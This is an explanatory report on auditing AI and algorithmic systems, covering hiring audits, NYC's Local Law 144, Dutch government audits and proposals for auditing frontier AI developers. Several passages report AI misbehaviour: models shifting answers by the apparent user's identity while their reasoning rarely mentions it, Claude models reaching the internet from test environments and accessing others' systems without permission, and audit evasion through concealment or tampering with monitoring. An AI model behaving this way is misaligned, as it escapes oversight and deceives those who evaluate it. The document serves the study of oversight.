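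Diakopoulos's rule of matching access to the scope of the audit is sensible for the hiring audit. Black-box access to the vendor's product is enough to find unequal scores. To learn whether the language model's developer could have prevented them, an auditor needs the developer's records. The three-layered approach assigns that work to the model and governance auditors.

### Who appears to be asking

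Some coding assistants pass the user's email address to the model. Zhong and colleagues tested whether such details affect the model's answers, in an experiment published in August 2026 through Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. They compared four groups of 70 identities: prominent people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public. They used the same questions for every identity, so any consistent difference in the answers came from the identity.

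The average effects were small. When the user seemed to be a prominent AI figure, the model was less confident about its own behaviour, put its chance of solving hard problems 1.5 percentage points lower, and graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

A few names had much larger effects, which averaging across people can hide. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, stated confidence fell by 5 points. Compared with the general public, the model treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often for Askell and 14 points more often for the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had sought or designed the special treatment.

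They then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. It lowered stated confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The models' written reasoning is becoming less useful as a warning of these shifts. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30 per cent of its reasoning traces, but the newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 per cent, although their behaviour still shifted. This makes Petri's progress on realism harder to interpret, because its developers measured realism by how often models mention a test.

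The experiment mostly measured what models say about themselves and how they grade, not how well they perform serious tasks. In a pilot, the researchers found no detectable effect on some tasks with more objective answers, such as judging whether a transcript contained cheating. A shift of one or two points couldn't explain a 15-point gap between men and women, but it could move a result across a limit if the result was already close to it. An easy precaution is to run part of the test from an ordinary recruiter's account and see whether the scores differ.

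### Sampling real use

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), an article in *Scientific American*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the identity study, isn't convinced by having people review random real conversations, because he says this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

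Chiodo is right that examining real use avoids some of the problems of an artificial test. If the auditor draws 1,000 assessments at random from the vendor's log, the model wrote them for real applicants and recruiters, so nobody has to guess whether a test resembled practice. This works well for common faults but not for rare ones. If the system confuses two people in one application out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such case. If the auditor finds none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000.

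Steinhardt's objection matters most before a launch, when there is no real use to sample, and for harms too serious to wait for. For example, an auditor shouldn't wait for a cyberattack to appear in the logs to find out whether a model helps with them. But Chiodo asked for sampling because tests alone aren't enough, and Steinhardt's objection doesn't show that they are. An auditor can use invented applications to look for faults before launch, then sample real ones each month to check for faults the tests missed, which can become new tests. The applicants' privacy still needs protection, and reviewers of the sample still have to know what to look for.

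### The conditions behind a score

A test result can depend more on how the questions are worded than on which model is tested. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models admit to being an AI, which COMPL-AI also checks, using 74 scenarios. Across 17 text models, disclosure rates in reply to direct questions ranged from 8 to 92 per cent. The wording of the question explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in replies, and the choice of model only 10 to 18 per cent. If two auditors compare vendors using different sets of questions, the differences between their results may therefore come mainly from the wording.

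Test results also depend on the number of attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from November, gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, in groups of four similar versions. The models solved almost every problem in at least one of several attempts, but they were much less consistent when given the same problem again or a slightly different version of it. Most of the inconsistency was in basic visual perception, where extra time to reason helped little.

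Suppose a model judges a difficult application correctly 70 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent. Over several attempts, it is much more likely to be correct at least once than to be correct every time.

- At least one of five attempts is right: 1 − 0.30⁵ = 0.998
- All five attempts are right: 0.70⁵ = 0.168

The first number is useful to someone who wants to know what a model could do, such as a hacker who can retry an attack until it works. The second is closer to what a recruiter needs if the system must give the same applicant the same answer every time. A report that says only that the model "solved" the problem could mean either.

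*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts, without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A record of this result also needs to state that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a mistake in the setup gave the model extra access at the start.

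The result remains impressive, but these conditions determine what it is evidence for. Switching off safeguards was deliberate and sensible, because the UK AI Security Institute wanted to know what the model can do if someone gets around them. The institute states that the results therefore don't reflect the public version. The missing defenders and the setup error also made the attack easier. Failure despite all this help would have been strong evidence that the model couldn't break into a similar network under harder conditions. Its success is weaker evidence of how it would do against an alert security team. Even for the same setup, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of about 78 per cent.

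Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this closely related model could find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The institute, however, found that GPT-6 Astra, too, could compromise Zero Energy, whose designers had reviewed its security. Both findings can be correct, because the targets differed, and the starting access, the time allowed and the meaning of "hardened" may have differed too. Readers can't tell from the headline findings alone whether the two results conflict.

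### What a framework has to specify

A framework should settle most of these conditions before the test, for the same reason that Hasan and colleagues choose their metrics in advance. For the hiring system, the invented plan might look like this:

| Condition | Entry in the audit plan |
|---|---|
| System | The vendor's product as recruiters use it, with its usual instructions and safeguards, and the exact version of the language model |
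| Inputs | 400 applications, each under three wordings of the job description that mean the same |
| Attempts | Five per application and wording. Any application whose decision changes counts as inconsistent. |
| Identity | An ordinary recruiter's account, with a fifth of the runs repeated under the auditor's name |
| Marking | A second language model marks the written assessments, and two recruiters mark 50 of them independently |
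| Access | Replies and decision logs, but no weights or training data |
| Limits | A gap of at most five points in true positive rates, and at most 2 per cent of decisions inconsistent |
| Records | Software version, settings and full logs, including failed runs |
| Expiry | A new test whenever the vendor changes the model or its instructions |

The plan involves 400 × 3 × 5, or 6,000 runs, before the repeats. Software can handle that many, but marking them all would take the recruiters too long, so they mark only 50 assessments. If they often disagree with the marking model, the auditor should not use its marks until she has found out why. The confidence interval for the gap between men and women has to reflect a sample of 400 people, however many runs there are.

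The framework should also specify what to do when a test departs from the plan. A setup error like the institute's doesn't necessarily make a result worthless, but the auditor has to report it, explain whether it made success more or less likely, and repeat the test if the verdict depends on it. The auditor should also report any conditions they can't establish. For example, if the vendor refuses to say which language model it uses, readers won't know when the result no longer applies.

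Finally, the auditor could use the method of *AuditBench* on a small scale. Before the main test, a colleague secretly adds an instruction to a copy of the system, such as one to mark down applicants with gaps in their employment. If her tests miss it, the auditor needs better tests before she can rely on a clean result. If they find it, she has some evidence that they would also find a similar fault in the real system, though they might still miss a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant.

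## Do audits change what organisations do?

An auditor whose tests find a planted fault still has to get someone to fix the real ones. People who start from measurement hope that publishing a number will embarrass the company or alarm its customers enough to bring this about, while those who start from a framework put more trust in a named official with a duty to respond. A few well-documented cases bear on this. In one, outsiders ran a test and the companies had no framework. In another, a city required a metric by law but little else. Dutch state auditors used a framework that covers both paperwork and performance, and Canada relies mostly on a questionnaire.

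### Naming three companies

For the Gender Shades audit, Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from their face. The products made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. The researchers published the results in 2018 and named the companies. None of the three had commissioned the audit or promised to act on it.

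Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the three products again on the same photographs. They also added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. These are the shares of darker-skinned women whom each product misclassified:

| Company | Named in 2018? | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
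| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini report that all three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women, which is too many for chance to explain the difference between Microsoft and Amazon.

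The two empty cells limit this comparison, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have done in the first audit. The follow-up can therefore compare the companies' final error rates but not how much each company improved. If Amazon had started with an error rate of 49 per cent, it would have improved as much as IBM without being named. That seems unlikely, because random guessing would do about as well. Kairos would have had to start at 40 per cent, which is high but more plausible. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs to expect in the follow-up and could have tuned their products to them.

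The audit probably sped up the improvements. All three companies quickly fixed the fault the researchers had described. But the fault was easy to fix, because a company could correct it by collecting more varied training data, which gave it a better product to sell and didn't require it to give up customers.

IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in June 2020. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to US police forces the same week. Campaigners had been citing the two audits for two years by then, but the announcements came during the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so it's hard to say how much the audits contributed.

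### A ratio required by law

*Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021) makes one fairness metric a legal requirement. It passed in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates.

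The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The ratios are based on selection rates if the tool selects candidates, or on the share of each group that scores above the median if the tool scores them.

An audit that compares how many men and women score above the median can miss a large disparity in who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 70 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.03 ÷ 0.07, or 0.43.

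The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.43 and keep using the algorithm under this law, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. So the warehouse employer doesn't need an audit if its recruiters give the score the same weight as the interview, but a competitor with identical software does if its recruiters give the score the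 most weight, and an applicant can't tell the two employers apart from outside.

### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, they spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, looking through its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. They then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

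| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **All** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both an audit report and a notice, but the researchers could not conclude that the other 380 were breaking the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover it, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have withheld a bad result. Some employers may also have emailed their notices to applicants, and the students wouldn't have seen these because they didn't submit applications. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which they can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many are required to.

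The results that employers did publish were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results.

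The law asks employers to publish their audit results, but it may be in an employer's interest not to. The fine is fairly low, at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year, and someone has to notice the violation first. If an employer publishes a ratio of 0.6, any rejected applicant's lawyer can use it as evidence. One employer in the researchers' pilot had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 and then taken it down. The researchers don't know why, and the employer didn't answer when they asked.

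The reports weren't much use to applicants either. Employers put them in page footers, drop-down menus and lists of other legal notices, and the students often failed to find one after clicking through more than a dozen pages. The published reports left out a fifth of the impact ratios, as the rules allow for groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

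Only one employer clearly reported changing what it did. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. That helped applicants only if its recruiters are fairer than its software, and the law doesn't require anyone to test the recruiters.

These figures date from the first months of enforcement, and the sample leans towards professional jobs. A later, wider search did not find many more audits. Gerchick et al. looked for every audit publicly available in early November 2024 and found 44 reports, some covering several audits. The city has hundreds of thousands of employers, although most are small and may not use such tools.

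### One violation or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received few. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's then head told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job, and was taking an "education-first approach".

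The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools in that time. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, so the low number of complaints may not mean that employers were behaving well.

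The department had checked what 32 companies had published and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases. A stricter reader will always find more, but this gap is too large to be explained by differences in judgement alone. According to DLA Piper, the department had a workbook for these checks but hadn't used it, and it hadn't consulted the city's own technology office. Nobody made the department use the workbook or consult the office.

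The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including proper routing of complaints, staff training, written procedures, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has since gained a bigger budget, more staff, a division for research and data analysis, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The warning also advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now. In October 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

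So employers have more reason to worry than they did in 2023, though how much more is unclear. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page on the hiring law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explains how to complain but lists no enforcement actions. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office within the department to handle complaints about AI. The office could recommend penalties but not impose them.

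### The Dutch state auditors

The Netherlands Court of Audit checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it chose nine algorithms that were in use and examined them without having to wait for agencies to volunteer. They included a program that matches traffic fines to number plates and one the police use to predict where crime will happen.

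The framework came from an earlier audit, *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The government had no list of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the court drew one up in consultation with government organisations. It covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as who can log in. It also considers ethical aspects. For each risk, it sets out what auditors should test and which questions they should ask. The EUROSAI IT Working Group, a network of European state auditors, reproduces the reasoning that the likelihood of a risk and the damage it could do depend on the sophistication of the technique, the quality of the data and the effect on citizens. A simple program that looks up addresses therefore carries less risk than one that predicts crime.

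Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements: the traffic-fine program, a system that decides whether people are medically fit to drive, and one that checks benefit payments. The court had picked its cases partly for their risk and their impact on the public, so the two-thirds failure rate can't be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms.

Testing outputs alone would not have revealed some of the failures. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the suppliers on who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, a gap that may not affect outputs until someone alters a record.

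Reading documents can show that an organisation hasn't checked a system for bias, but not whether the system is biased. The identity office used an algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs and couldn't verify for itself that the judgements were correct. The court warned that this could lead to discrimination. To find out whether it did, someone would have to run photographs of people with different skin colours through the system and count the rejections, much as Buolamwini and Gebru had done. The court similarly found that the police did not check their system for bias, which is a serious omission but not evidence that its predictions are biased.

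Testing the police system would also be harder than testing the passport one. The obvious method, comparing its predictions with recorded crime, could make a biased system appear accurate, because the police record more crime where they patrol more. The auditor would need other data, such as victim surveys. A framework can help someone notice this before the test, which is one of the better arguments for having both a framework and a tool.

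The minister responsible for digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings and to report to parliament before the summer. The police and the migration service, two of the three organisations that had failed on several counts, sent replies that the Netherlands Court of Audit found "particularly worrying" because they seemed to contradict what the minister intended (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The court could publish its findings and send them to parliament, but only the ministers in charge could make an agency comply.

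The court also noted that switching off an algorithm can have drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A tally of audits that "led to change" would probably count a switched-off system as a success regardless of what replaced it.

Two years later the court looked at the government's AI more broadly. It counted 433 systems that agencies were using or had tested, and nobody had properly assessed the risks of around half of them (DutchNews, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). Only 5 per cent were in the official register of algorithms. These figures show that the lesson had not spread very far, but they don't establish that the 2022 audit achieved little outside the agencies it examined, because there is no comparable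 count from before it and many of the 433 systems were experiments.

### Who completes Canada's questionnaire

Canada's impact assessment comes closest of these cases to a framework without measurement, because its questionnaire involves no testing. Even counting who complies is difficult. In April 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario launched a register of 303 automated tools, almost all in federal agencies, compiled from news reports, parliamentary documents and freedom-of-information requests. The government had published only around 20 completed assessments by then.

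Dividing one number by the other would be unfair, because the directive doesn't cover many tools, such as older systems and programs that only sort a department's internal documents. But the problem seen in New York recurs here. The department decides whether its own system supports a decision, so a reader who finds no assessment can't tell whether the system is exempt or the department failed to comply. The government has since published its own register of more than 400 systems. Readers could tell the difference if every entry showed whether the directive applied, why, and where to find the assessment.

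Publication is only the first step towards knowing whether the questionnaire changes what departments build. Someone would also have to compare a system's design before the first assessment with its design at launch. Departments complete the questionnaire twice, so the material for this comparison should exist. If the answers hardly differ, either the first design was good or nobody learned anything from the form.

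### A more telling comparison

Gender Shades, the one audit with no framework on the companies' side, produced the fastest and largest improvement, while the Canadian case has produced no measured improvement. Measurement alone does not explain the Gender Shades result, because New York had measurement too. Buolamwini and Gebru also controlled the scope and publication of their audit. They chose which products to test, no company could declare itself exempt, and the results were published whether or not they were flattering. In New York, employers control all three.

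The settings also differ in other ways. Microsoft was competing for customers, while the Dutch government had no competitors for services such as issuing passports. The Dutch audit came a year after a scandal in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and the cabinet had resigned, so ministers had strong reasons to look responsible whatever the auditors said. With four cases and at least four differences between them, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

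Research on pollution audits has isolated the effect of the rules governing auditors. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some of the plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The plants in the comparison group faced the same limit and the same kind of measurement, but different rules about who chose, paid and checked the auditor.

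The Gujarat result supports critics who care about auditor independence, and anyone who thinks a framework should contain rules to protect it. It applies only partly to AI. Pollution has an agreed unit and a legal limit, and Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, whereas New York's law specifies a unit of measurement but sets no limit.

A government that already has an inventory of its AI systems could quite feasibly run an equivalent experiment. The Dutch court could draw 200 of the 433 systems at random, audit 100, and look at all 200 again a year later. If a given kind of fault had been fixed in half of the audited systems and 30 per cent of the others, a gap that large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand if audits had no effect. With more systems, the court could also split the audited group, giving some agencies test results alone, some a framework review with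 a named official and a deadline, and some both. Such an experiment would come much closer to showing whether audits change what organisations do than another comparison between countries would.

The comparison wouldn't be perfect. Agencies in the unaudited group would read about the audits and might make improvements in advance, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. An auditor who discovered that an unaudited system was harming people could not ethically leave it alone for a year. Since agencies can improve their results on a document review most quickly by writing more documents, the final check would also have to measure what happens to applicants and claimants, using tests the agencies hadn't seen.

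## What audits of frontier AI companies need

The Dutch auditors checked nine government algorithms against a list of basic requirements. There is no agreed list of this kind for the companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. Government institutes and specialist firms run many tests on the models themselves, looking for dangerous abilities before release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. But a developer's risks also depend on whether a thief could copy its models, what it runs inside the company, and who can stop a release.

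At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read the replies. They usually worked under confidential contracts, each with its own terms, and developers' reports sometimes didn't name them. Brundage and colleagues found no audit criteria that were universally accepted or detailed enough. Since then, six companies have promised audits and three US states have passed laws about them, mostly without settling what an audit should contain.

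### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls independently. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. If an evaluator is enough, a company could choose a firm that only tests models and does not examine the staff and procedures that largely determine whether controls work.

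The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text leaves room for later laws. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have their board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could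 therefore meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit is unfinished.

The auditor is due a month before the standards. This order may help, because auditors need time to learn how a company works and can warn early if a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later have to judge their own work, much like a certifier who consults on a management system and then certifies it. The auditor's task is also unclear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that can be read as assigning the auditor to "monitor model safety". If the auditor does the monitoring, someone else should assess whether it works.

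### Laws in three states

Illinois has gone further than the accord. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It goes beyond the earlier Californian and New York laws on AI safety by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028.

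The auditor checks whether the company complies with its own published safety policy. The law calls this policy a "frontier AI framework". It sets out how the company manages severe risks, so it differs from an auditing framework, which sets out how to conduct an audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the topics the policy must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models, but the company decides what to promise on each topic.

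According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and requires a summary and a redacted report to be published within 30 days of the audit. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue and roughly what Brundage and colleagues think a moderately thorough audit would cost. The fine alone therefore gives a company little reason to pay for a good audit, though the risk of bad publicity might give it one.

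California and Virginia have started by addressing who can audit AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that under California's SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The registry could keep out incompetent firms, but depending on how the state defines an AI audit, it could also stop unregistered academics from testing a product without the company's consent, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

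### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have written the fullest proposal for what these auditors should do. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both rely on secure access to non-public information. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

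The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harm that emerges as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. It also leaves out companies that only build on someone else's model, such as the hiring vendor.

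Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the readiness dates are forecasts made in January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | Evidence and access | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Prompts to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
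| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
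| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They reserve AAL-4 for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

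They count METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits, but concede that people in some other fields wouldn't call such an engagement an audit. At this level, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. The levels are useful mainly because they make this reliance explicit. "Independently audited" could describe three weeks of testing or three years of inspections, and the public descriptions of the accord don't specify a level.

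### Where tests stop and records begin

A company's claims need different kinds of evidence. Here are four invented ones:

| The company's claim | What a test can contribute | What records and interviews must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Our chatbot won't help amateurs carry out serious cyberattacks | Whether testers can get such help, with and without safeguards | What the company has changed since the test |
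| We test every model before our staff use it | Whether repeating a sample of the tests gives the reported results | A complete list of models, with dates of testing and first use |
| Outsiders can't steal our models | Whether hired hackers can break in | Who has access, and how the company handled past incidents |
| Our safety team can stop a release | Very little | Cases where the team objected, and private interviews with its members |

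The fourth claim is probably the hardest to verify. Duball summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the report, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing. An auditor would have needed those records, or a conversation with staff who trusted that their names would stay out of the audit report, because prompting a model would not have uncovered the emails.

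Testing only the public product can also miss the model that causes harm. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models, during evaluation, reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. An auditor therefore has to examine where and how the company runs its own tests, as well as their results.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, an auditor might examine the best-behaved model in a large collection. The company might change a filter a week after the test, or connect a safe chatbot to software that lets it act on its own. The public product might also be secure while the computers that store the model are not.

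An auditor can look for systems that the company hasn't mentioned by comparing its computing capacity with its records. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, which is 9 million chip-days. If its records account for only 8.1 million, the missing 900,000 would be enough to run 10,000 chips for the whole period. The gap could be due to broken hardware, careless bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run, so the auditor would need to ask the company about it. At the first two levels, the auditor would mostly have to trust the company's answer.

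Auditors still need to run tests even when they have all these records. A company can document that a safeguard works, but someone has to try to get past it. Auditors also need to confirm that the tested model is the one customers receive, which they can do by comparing statistical signatures of the two. The samples of real use that Chiodo recommends are in the company's logs, so auditors need access to those too.

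### What the companies offer and what they want to control

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key developers have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to ensure that the results are useful. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown in AI development, and said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

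Publication is more contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because they worry about trade secrets. Some secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would help people who want to build one, and a competitor could learn a lot from training logs. But readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contains dangerous instructions or a result that embarrasses the company.

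Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. They would let the company correct factual errors and have its objections recorded. A sensible addition would be to give the auditor the final say on redactions, with a stated reason for each, and to bar redaction of the verdict, the assurance level and any refusal of access. Brundage and colleagues also say that the auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

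Control over publication matters less if the auditor is already reluctant to criticise. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and prohibits pay that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard still doesn't cover recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers.

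In a small field, people move between AI developers and evaluators, and an evaluator who writes a harsh report may worry about getting access next time. Bak-Coleman imagines an exaggerated conflict of interest, in which a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation firm. Their father invested in the AI company, and his charity funds the evaluation firm. During an evaluation of the sister's company, she offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

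To reduce conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and they don't want lead auditors to own shares directly in the companies they audit. They would allow some exceptions because so few people have the expertise. For example, recent employees of an AI company could work on narrow technical questions under someone else's lead.

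The small number of clients could also compromise an auditor's independence. In other fields, that independence comes into question when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. An audit firm whose fees came equally from the six signatories, and from no one else, would get 16.7 per cent from each. To stay below those levels, it would need other clients or someone else to pay for the audits.

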